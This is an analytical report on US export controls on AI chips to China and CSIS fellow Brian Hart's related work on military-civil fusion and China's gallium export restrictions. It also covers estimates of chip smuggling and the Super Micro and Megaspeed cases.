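# Brian Hart on US chip export controls against China

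## Brian Hart, the chip controls and their military aim

Brian Hart is a fellow and the deputy director of the China Power Project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He studies Chinese foreign and security policy, China's armed forces and defence industry, Taiwan, and Chinese technology policy. He also helps to lead Hidden Reach, a CSIS initiative that uses satellite imagery and publicly available data to study neglected sources of Chinese influence. He has recently co-written pieces on subjects including China's military base in Djibouti and possible Chinese intelligence sites in Cuba.

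Export controls are rules that forbid selling listed goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Since October 2022, BIS has used them to limit China's supply of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. AI chips are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models.

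Hart appears to have published very little on the chip controls themselves. None of the ten latest items on his CSIS page deals with them. His most closely related work is a February 2025 paper on military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and defence industry so that advances in one serve the other, and a series of co-written studies of gallium, a chipmaking metal whose export China has restricted. Most of what CSIS publishes on chip controls comes from his colleagues. For instance, Gregory Allen has written on the December 2024 rules, and Wessner (2026) argued in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. CSIS takes no institutional positions and attributes each publication's views to its authors, so these arguments are not Hart's. Melanie Hart, who worked on semiconductor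 policy at the State Department, is a different person.

### The rules, 2022 to 2026

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time, and a GPU does thousands of them at once. The best AI chips also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers wire thousands together, which makes the speed of the links important too. US rules have at various times been based on a chip's arithmetic speed, memory and links. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has repeatedly responded by reducing whichever property the current rule measured.

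The first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies, putting Huawei and others on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In October 2022 the Biden administration went further and controlled the technology itself, restricting certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for advanced computing. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for Congress, Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers by cutting the speed of the chip-to-chip link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. These chips were still powerful, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

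BIS closed that route in October 2023. It began judging chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. The A800 and H800 failed the new test. BIS also extended licence requirements to some purchases anywhere in the world by companies headquartered in China, which could otherwise have taken delivery through a foreign branch. Nvidia responded with another set of chips for China, including the H20.

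In December 2024 BIS imposed China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on equipment for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. Some experts regard HBM as the tightest bottleneck in China's own production of AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. At the same time, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List and widened the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods that foreign firms make with American technology. The wider rule brought South Korean firms operating in China within its reach.

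In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to stop China from getting computing power through third countries. The second Trump administration rescinded it in May. BIS also told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. (The Congressional Research Service's timeline puts this in May 2025, but the Nvidia securities filing it cites dates from April 9.) By August BIS had approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

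A larger reversal followed on December 8, 2025, when, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

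The conditions cap total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent barred organisations from using the chips remotely. Companies headquartered in China that want the chips for a site in another country still face a presumption of denial.

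In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, calculated that the volume cap allows 850,000 H200s for China. They started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million in all, assumed that 85% went to American customers, and halved the result. They also explained how the government can collect its 25% fee even though the US Constitution restricts taxes on exports. If chips made in Taiwan must pass through an American laboratory on their way to China, the government can charge the fee as an import tariff.

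Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, justified the change by saying that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Policy has not settled since. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026). In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds see Washington as still choosing between using the controls to bargain and enforcing them, and think a middle path is more likely than either.

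### TPP for three chips

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. *BIS Reverses Course*, from the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The formula includes bit length because a chip of this kind does about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. At 8 bits the H200 does roughly 1,979 trillion, which gives the same TPP, so a maker gains nothing by quoting a different format.

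The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed but different memory. Nvidia lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, below the October 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2023: TPP of 4,800 or more | January 2026: TPP under 21,000 and bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Meets it, so needs a licence | Qualifies for case-by-case review |
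| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Misses it | Within both limits |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Meets it, so needs a licence | Qualifies for case-by-case review |

The 2023 rule has a second, lower threshold of 2,400 for chips that are also fairly dense, and the H20 scores 32 points below it. The chip's density is also low, because Nvidia disabled much of a large chip instead of designing a small one. The Congressional Research Service is referring to this practice when it describes American firms "calibrating" GPUs to fall just below the thresholds.

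But the H20 also has faster memory than the H100, which matters a lot when a trained model is answering users. TPP does not measure memory speed. So although the H20 passed every numerical test in the 2023 rule, it was still useful enough that BIS restricted it in 2025 by dealing with Nvidia directly. The January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

The new limits are looser than the old ones. The H200 scores more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times as high as the H20. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200, scores 20,800 by Introl's calculation, just under the new limit of 21,000. That limit looks more like a number chosen to fit two products the administration had already decided to let through than a technical judgement about where military danger begins.

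### Why restrict a whole country

Washington has given more than one reason for the controls. The Congressional Research Service lists the aims of slowing China's capabilities "including in defense and intelligence", keeping the American lead in chips and AI, and hindering China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry. A rule could achieve some of these aims and not others. One that held back Chinese chatbots without affecting the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would succeed as industrial policy but fail as a military measure. The argument from military-civil fusion connects the aims and explains why the rules cover all of China and not only military buyers.

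In CSIS's *Unpacking Expanding Export Controls and Military-Civil Fusion* (2020), William Reinsch, Jack Caporal and John Hoffner trace military-civil fusion to a 1978 slogan of Deng Xiaoping's. It became part of China's national strategy in 2014, and Xi Jinping has led a central commission for it since January 2017. The U.S. State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* described a key part of it as eliminating the barriers between China's civilian research and commercial sectors and its defence industry. On the same page, Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, warned companies that an "enormous risk" remained despite Chinese assurances of peaceful use.

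Older export rules depended on such assurances. Until 2020 an American firm could ship some dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to China without a licence if the buyer was a civilian with a civilian purpose. BIS abolished that exemption in rules issued in April 2020. Reinsch and his co-authors attribute the change to fusion policy, which they say includes a legal power to make Chinese companies hand products to the PLA, regardless of the exporting country's wishes. The goods may therefore end up with the military even if the buyer was honest about its plans at the time of the sale. They mention recent cases in which aviation and naval technology went legally to commercial customers and then illegally to the armed forces.

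Adding more names to the Entity List has limits, because an entry covers only a particular organisation and the subsidiaries listed with it, and organisations can restructure. Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved research teams and chip design skills to it. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to buying American technology. Listing a buyer doesn't guarantee that sales to it will stop, even when its name is obvious. The American firm Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 to charges over sales of chip design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, although BIS had listed that university in 2015. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on investment in China, a lawmaker concluded that fusion "undermines an entity-by-entity sanctions approach" and that country-wide prohibitions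 on key technologies are needed.

The case is stronger for AI chips than for most goods, because the same GPU can rank shopping results in the afternoon and process drone footage at night without being moved. A submarine part has few civilian uses, so an inspector who finds one in the wrong place has reason to suspect diversion. Egan and Sanders add that a military customer doesn't need to possess the chip, since it can rent time on one through the cloud, and that Chinese law requires commercial firms to assist military and security organisations.

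The January 2026 rule is hard to reconcile with the case for restricting all of China. It requires exporters to certify that no barred military user is involved, and it depends on Chinese companies to screen their own customers and report on them. The US is therefore trusting buyers again, although it now requires more paperwork. As CNAS argues, the certifications are worth little if military-civil fusion is what Washington has said it is since 2020. For them to be worth something, the reason for restricting a whole country must have been weaker than officials claimed, and the administration has not explained which it believes.

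### Hart's paper and the dispute over fusion

Hart's "Renewing America's Approach to Countering China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy" appeared on February 19, 2025 in the *National Security Papers* of the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Project on the Future of US-China Relations. The series also included papers by Amanda Hsiao on Taiwan and Ketian Zhang on the South China Sea, and the project held a webinar on national security, Taiwan and the South China Sea the next day. Hart had presented on national security at the project's workshop with Chinese scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing in July 2024. The title of his paper doesn't indicate a position on chip controls. Martin Chorzempa wrote the cohort's paper on export controls as such, which appeared in the project's *Trade & Competitiveness Papers*.

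Analysts disagree about how well military-civil fusion works. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and another fellow of the Penn project, argued in an April 2025 paper that it is less effective than Washington supposes. An earlier essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which CNAS (2020) excerpted, predicted that China's bureaucratic approach would "waste considerable time and money" and that Beijing's attempts to control innovation would more likely stifle it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2023) judged that the strategy had yet to yield new weapons. It still recommended that Washington act early, but without broad restrictions that would hurt America.

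On the other side, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) found "rapid progress" in military AI and attributed it to the use of commercial advances. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2024, treated fusion as a core feature of the rivalry between the Chinese Communist Party and the democracies. They called for much more than export controls in response, including rebuilding Western industry.

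The two assessments from 2023 conflict less than they seem to. A new missile or submarine takes many years and a specialised industry to build, but an army can adopt a company's software for sorting images or planning routes within months. Military-civil fusion could therefore be disappointing in general and still work for AI, which is what the chip controls target.

Egan and Sanders offer some evidence on that narrower point, citing a dataset on Chinese military purchasing from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one AI-related PLA contract were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. This counts against the stronger forms of scepticism, because it shows that the PLA regularly gets AI from the ordinary private sector. But the dataset only counts suppliers, so it doesn't show whether their products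 were any good or needed advanced American chips. A military can also buy AI from private firms without a fusion strategy, as the Pentagon does through contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The case for applying the chip controls to the whole country rests on the claim that nobody outside China can keep a chip in a civilian data centre from being used for military work. The sceptics quoted here do not dispute that claim, and the case does not depend on Beijing's commissions and plans working well, so the efficiency of fusion may be the wrong thing to argue about. The sceptics' doubts do matter when weighing the controls' benefits against their harms. If the PLA is slow to turn commercial AI into usable capability, each chip withheld from a Chinese company adds less to military safety, while the lost sales and the push towards Chinese substitutes do just as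 much harm.

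## China's retaliation: Hart's work on gallium

Since July 2023, Hart has co-written four studies of gallium that address the risk of China retaliating against the chip controls. He and his CSIS co-authors, Matthew Funaiole and Aidan Powers-Riggs, argue that China makes nearly all the world's raw gallium, that American radars and missile defences depend on it, and that Beijing can therefore respond to limits on chips by limiting gallium exports.

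Gallium goes mainly into chips that handle radio signals, light or electrical power, whereas the Nvidia GPUs that BIS restricts are made of silicon. A gallium shortage would therefore hurt American radar makers much more directly than American AI developers.

### From bauxite to radar

Gallium is a by-product, mostly of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne on average, according to Schnebele (2026) in *Gallium*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary. Refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda to extract alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and some of the gallium dissolves too. To recover it, a plant can pass the liquid through a resin that binds the gallium, then wash the metal out. The industry calls the result, which is about 99.99% pure, low-purity or primary gallium. Chipmakers need a purer grade, which refiners in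 several countries make from primary gallium.

The supply of gallium therefore depends on whether aluminium companies install the extra equipment. They have little commercial reason to, because the world uses roughly 700 tonnes a year, which would have cost less than $500 million at the European price of May 2025.

In CSIS's *Mineral Monopoly* (July 2023), Hart and his co-authors describe how subsidies and tax breaks helped Chinese aluminium output grow from 4.2 million tonnes in 2000 to 40.2 million in 2022, while Beijing required producers to add gallium recovery. Chinese output of low-purity gallium rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 in 2015. The resulting glut disrupted prices, and Kazakhstan stopped primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. The glut doesn't explain America's own dependence, because the United States last produced primary gallium in 1987, well before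 the Chinese boom.

Gallium's military value comes mostly from gallium nitride, which makes chips that tolerate higher voltages and temperatures than silicon ones. Many modern radars contain thousands of these chips. If each chip can put out more power without overheating, the radar can track smaller objects from farther away, at nearly twice the distance according to the CSIS team. American forces are fitting such radars to Patriot missile units, destroyers and F-35 fighters. Schnebele lists silicon and other substitutes for some civilian uses but finds no effective one for many defence applications.

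### The 2023 licences

On July 3, 2023, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, another chip material, would need licences from August 1 and would have to disclose the end users. *Mineral Monopoly*, published within weeks, put China's share of raw gallium at 98% and reported a 27% price rise in the first week. Hart and his co-authors described the licences as a response to American, Japanese and Dutch controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and as a warning.

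A month later *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, by Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, cited a 2022 estimate by Geological Survey experts that losing 30% of gallium supply could cut American output by $602 billion, or 2.1% of GDP. In their 2025 study the CSIS team cited a newer Geological Survey estimate of $8 billion for a complete Chinese embargo. The estimate fell by a factor of 75 even though the assumed disruption was worse, which makes it a poor basis for policy. Gallium's defence uses are a better reason to worry about its supply.

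The August paper also connects gallium with military-civil fusion. Funaiole and his co-authors describe a decade of espionage and company purchases, some by organisations linked to the PLA, aimed at foreign gallium chip technology. They present the results as an example of fusion. In 2021 the state radar maker CETC released a family of gallium nitride radars that it claimed could easily detect stealth aircraft.

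They proposed five remedies:

- Recover gallium at the one American plant that processes bauxite, in Louisiana.
- Help allies such as Germany and Australia to produce it.
- Recycle more manufacturing scrap.
- Keep a year's supply for the defence industry.
- Publish better data on a market that few people had studied.

The stockpile would need regular turnover, because pure gallium keeps for only about a year.

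At first Beijing enforced the licensing rules lightly. According to Microwave Journal's *The Need to De-Risk Gallium Material Supply Chains*, Chinese gallium exports fell to zero in August 2023, but from September the ministry appeared to approve permits even for US-based firms.

### The ban and the resin

China banned sales of gallium to the United States on December 3, 2024, a day after BIS tightened its chip controls. The order had two clauses, and the difference between them became important later.

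| Date | China's step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences and disclosure of end users for all gallium and germanium exports | In force |
| December 2024, first clause | No dual-use goods for US military users or military purposes | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | No gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials for the US in principle, and stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
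| January 2025 | Controls on technology for extracting gallium | Not covered by the suspension |

Hart, Funaiole and Powers-Riggs examined the effects of China's gallium controls in CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*, published in the summer of 2025 with three co-authors from Rovjok, a Finnish minerals data firm. Their main evidence is the gap between prices inside and outside China. By early 2024 gallium cost nearly twice as much outside China as inside, and in May 2025 the price in Rotterdam reached $687 per kilogram, more than 150% above its level before the controls. Chinese prices had also risen, from $240 in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024 according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), but by mid-2025 China had a surplus and prices there were falling. Sellers with surplus metal would normally ship it to the buyers paying more, so the fact that they didn't is good evidence that the state was stopping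 them.

The ban also applied to anyone in any country who passed Chinese gallium on to an American buyer. A Japanese or German refiner that served American customers now risked losing its supply from China. Since the American market for the raw metal is small, Hart and his co-authors thought many suppliers would decide that selling to it wasn't worth the risk.

The controls on extraction technology could last longer than the ban. One Chinese company, Sunresin, makes as much as 90% of the world's supply of the best gallium-binding resin, and alternatives cost more and wear out sooner. Industry sources reported that exports of the resin stopped after the ministry moved to control the technology in January 2025. The controls follow the same logic as American limits on chipmaking equipment, which restrict China's ability to make chips as well as its supply of them. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks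 vs. Chips* (2025) made the same comparison for an earlier Chinese ban on machinery for making rare earth magnets.

Hart and his co-authors doubted that high prices would attract new gallium producers without government help, because China could flood the market once a competitor had built its plant and ruin the investor. They therefore wanted Washington to buy gallium jointly with Japan, Canada and the European Union at guaranteed minimum prices. They also proposed matching funds for recovery equipment at existing refineries and a stockpile of at least 50 tonnes over five years. They calculated that producers outside China could add up to 170 tonnes a year, about 24% of world supply, if even some of the projects then planned went ahead.

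### What the truce changed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for gallium and other minerals, which it called "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But the order that China's commerce ministry issued about a week later only suspended the second clause of the December 2024 ban for a year, and didn't mention the 2023 licensing requirements.

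Six months later Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, found little sign of relief. China's exports of raw gallium to all countries had fallen 94% in 2025 and had not recovered. US customs recorded almost no gallium arriving from China after March 2025, except about three kilograms in July. By April 2026 the price outside China had reached a record $1,850 per kilogram, while the price inside China held steady. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers and has plants in both countries, reported that it generally received permits to export from China to Asia and Europe but had received none for American customers.

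They offered four possible explanations: a backlog of applications, real concern about military use, a desire to favour Chinese chipmakers, and a desire to keep leverage in negotiations. They did not choose between them, but AXT's experience is evidence against a simple backlog, which should have delayed permits for Europe as well. Finished wafers were leaving for friendlier markets while raw metal hardly left China at all, as one would expect if Beijing wanted to keep the material for its own manufacturers. The refusals to American buyers fit either the military explanation or the bargaining one, and the trade data cannot distinguish between the two.

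The proposed remedies had become more modest by then. Powers-Riggs and his co-authors warned that large government purchases could push prices higher still in a market already short of gallium, and they expected no new plant to reach full capacity before mid-2027. In the short term, they recommended diplomacy. The delay had raised the cost of buying fifty tonnes from about $34 million at the May 2025 price to about $93 million at the April 2026 price, even before any effect of the purchase itself on the market.

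Chinese exports have since resumed on a small scale. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reported that China shipped 6,000 kilograms to Japan in May and none to any other country. On November 24 the ministry extended the suspension of the ban by only two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund called this "not an elimination of China's export-control regime" (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. The clause against American military users never lapsed (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026), so the truce gave no relief to the radar programmes that most concern Hart.

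### Were the controls symbolic?

Other CSIS researchers disagreed with Hart's team from the start. Soon after the July 2023 announcement, Alexander Holderness and his co-authors judged in *Understanding China’s Gallium Sanctions* that the licences might be "mostly symbolic". They pointed out that China accounted for only 29% of world gallium exports in 2021. Japan could refine imported metal, recycle scrap and make some primary gallium from zinc, and Germany and Australia could reopen old plants. They expected costs to rise but thought China could not cut off access completely.

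The two teams disagree because they measured China's share differently. Holderness and his co-authors counted exports, including metal that other countries had refined or recycled. Hart's team counted primary production and asked where the refiners got their metal. Holderness and his co-authors put China's share of Japan's imports at 22%, in a category that combined gallium with other minerals, and concluded that Japanese refining was fairly safe. *Beyond Rare Earths* reports that about 60% of the material Japan refines is primary gallium from China and the rest is scrap. Japan itself produced about three tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, while China produced about 900.

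Events have mostly supported Hart's view of supply. When *Beyond Rare Earths* appeared, the German plant whose restart was announced in 2021 was still not expected to restart until 2027. A second CSIS assessment, *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, called the December 2024 ban "largely symbolic" because Chinese gallium had already stopped going directly to the United States. But the following year, China's gallium exports worldwide collapsed, including those to the countries that supplied American buyers.

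It is less clear whether this did much harm. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China’s Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, make the best case that it didn't. They argue that a successful embargo should reduce consumption, and American consumption did not fall. Schnebele's figures show 18,700 kilograms in 2024 and an estimated 19,000 in 2025, the year of the ban. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms. Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that the United States switched to other suppliers at higher prices, which left China without lasting leverage.

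This is strong evidence that the ban failed to stop American industry in 2025, but weaker evidence that the danger has passed. The official consumption figure leaves out much of the gallium that arrives inside wafers, magnets and lights. The CSIS team estimates that including it could bring the total to 200 tonnes. The surge in metal imports may also overstate the new supply. Powers-Riggs and his co-authors note that Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, probably moves metal back and forth between its Canadian and American plants, and customs counts it at each crossing. Most of the other replacement suppliers recycle scrap that began as Chinese gallium. Recycling can fill a gap for a while, but it cannot replace primary production indefinitely.

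High prices alone are unlikely to do much damage. A THAAD missile-defence battery needs about 77 kilograms of gallium, which would have cost around $142,000 at the record price, a trivial part of the battery's total cost. China's leverage depends on whether buyers can get the metal. So far Hart's team has shown scarcity, refused permits and very high prices. *Beyond Rare Earths* conceded that the full effect on sensitive production lines "remains unclear", and the 2026 paper doesn't name a weapons programme that stopped for lack of gallium. Holderness and his co-authors were wrong about how quickly alternatives would appear, but their prediction that China could not cut off access completely has held up.

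### Does retaliation make the chip controls a mistake?

In *Beyond Rare Earths*, Hart and his co-authors write that China tightened its gallium restrictions "in response to expanding U.S. technology restrictions". The timing supports this claim, especially in December 2024, when the two countries' measures came one day apart. Chinese state media also presented the 2023 licence requirements as a response to the chip controls, although the ministry insisted that it was not targeting any country.

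The chip rules probably explain the timing of the ban better than they explain China's policy as a whole. China passed a law allowing countermeasures against foreign export controls in 2020, and the regulations behind the ban took effect on December 1, 2024, the day before BIS acted, so Beijing evidently had the means ready. It has since restricted minerals over other disputes, responding to American tariffs in February and April 2025 and cutting off Japan in early 2026 during a quarrel over Taiwan and security. Dropping the chip controls would remove one reason for China to use this power, but the United States would still be exposed in a dispute over something else.

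None of the four studies claims that the retaliation makes the chip controls a mistake. Their remedies all aim to reduce dependence on China, and none involves selling it more chips. Powers-Riggs and his co-authors treat it as a danger that gallium could help Beijing "extract concessions on technology export controls". *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, by other CSIS researchers, comes closest to criticizing the controls. It argues that Washington has often targeted Chinese weak points "without fully anticipating the potential for Chinese retaliation". Hart's findings support this objection to poor preparation. The United States began restricting advanced chips in October 2022 with no gallium stockpile and no domestic primary production.

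China's mineral controls do seem to have influenced American policy, but mainly through rare earths, a different group of metals used in magnets. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China's rare earth controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a less aggressive technology policy, including looser rules on AI chips. He still favours strict chip controls. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, America's hold over semiconductors would outlast China's hold over rare earths if both governments pushed as hard as they could.

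Carnegie's researchers add that mineral leverage weakens with use, because each ban gives other countries a reason to pay for new sources. This has started to happen with gallium. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would invest about $174 million in a plant at an Australian alumina refinery, with Australian and Japanese partners, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*. The plant's planned output of 100 tonnes a year is more than five times official US consumption. American work on a replacement for the Chinese resin is at a much earlier stage. Semiconductor Today's *Indium Corp and Ames National Lab team to establish US gallium supply* describes a partnership announced in June that will make materials in batches of up to hundreds of grams.

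If the Australian plant works, gallium will give Washington little reason to hold back on chip controls. Until then, Beijing can threaten to restore the full ban whenever Washington considers a new chip rule. The current suspension of the ban expires in January.

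## Smuggling, stockpiling and allied cooperation

The benefit of US chip controls depends on how much restricted technology China still gets access to, and it gets quite a lot. Smugglers bring in AI chips, and Chinese firms stock up before new rules take effect. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has made processors that ended up with Huawei. China's largest source of restricted technology may be chips that its companies rent in other countries.

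Hart does not appear to have commented publicly on any of this, and his proposals for working with allies concern gallium. In November 2026, his CSIS colleague Emily Harding called on policymakers to look harder at advanced chip exports because, she said, Chinese companies had obtained and copied leading technology, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

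### How much gets through

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The unit does not include memory, so it undervalues the H20, which counts as 0.15 of an H100.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the total computing power available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 million sold worldwide. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, covers only smuggling and gives a higher figure for it than ChinaTalk does.

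| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Company filings |
| Smuggled, by ChinaTalk's estimate | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Press reports, court cases, simulation |
| Smuggled, by Epoch AI's estimate | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | The same kinds of evidence, in more detail |
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
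| Chinese designs, including Huawei's | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |

A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing power that China's models would need and reached nearly the same figure, but ChinaTalk is confident in its figure only to within a factor of ten.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips had gone missing from legitimate supply chains. These came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Epoch lowered the figure because some allegations may be false, then raised it because some smuggling goes unnoticed. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but allowed for anything from a tenth to well over half. That share is mostly a guess, informed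 partly by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The adjusted total was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

At the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers, but each might sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who bypass dealers, they estimated about 700,000 chips.

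The two methods agree with each other and with ChinaTalk, but the estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from an earlier model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at CNAS, who estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk used the same estimate as its starting point. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public, so another large indictment could easily change it again. CNAS (2025) put smuggled chips at anywhere from 1% to 40% of China's capacity for training AI.

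Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted of servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would amount to around 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap makes it harder to believe that smuggling is trivial, although the two countries' records could also differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently.

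### The 2026 cases

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia said in response that strict compliance was a priority and that it did not service diverted systems, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*.

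The $2.5 billion covers everything that went to an intermediary company. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China, in April and May 2025, though it also alleges that most of the servers went there. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, gives a reason to believe that most did. The intermediary was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred. These are still charges, whereas the much smaller Hao Global case has a plea deal, which covers 1,776 H100s.

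Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, is harder to judge. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all the rest in other warehouses, but it hasn't published a count. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the Justice Department has taken over the investigation.

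The 50,000 missing chips, most of them newer than the H100, also matter for the estimates because they account for nearly 40% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

A separate question is whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company. If it was, its suppliers needed licences even for chips that never left Southeast Asia, because the October 2023 rule extended licensing to Chinese companies' purchases abroad. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) sets out the timeline in CFR's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singapore entity three weeks after the rule, and four days later Nvidia certified the company as a cloud partner. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went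 on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about these issues to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang said, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In May 2025, he had said there was no evidence of diversion. As recently as October 2026, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

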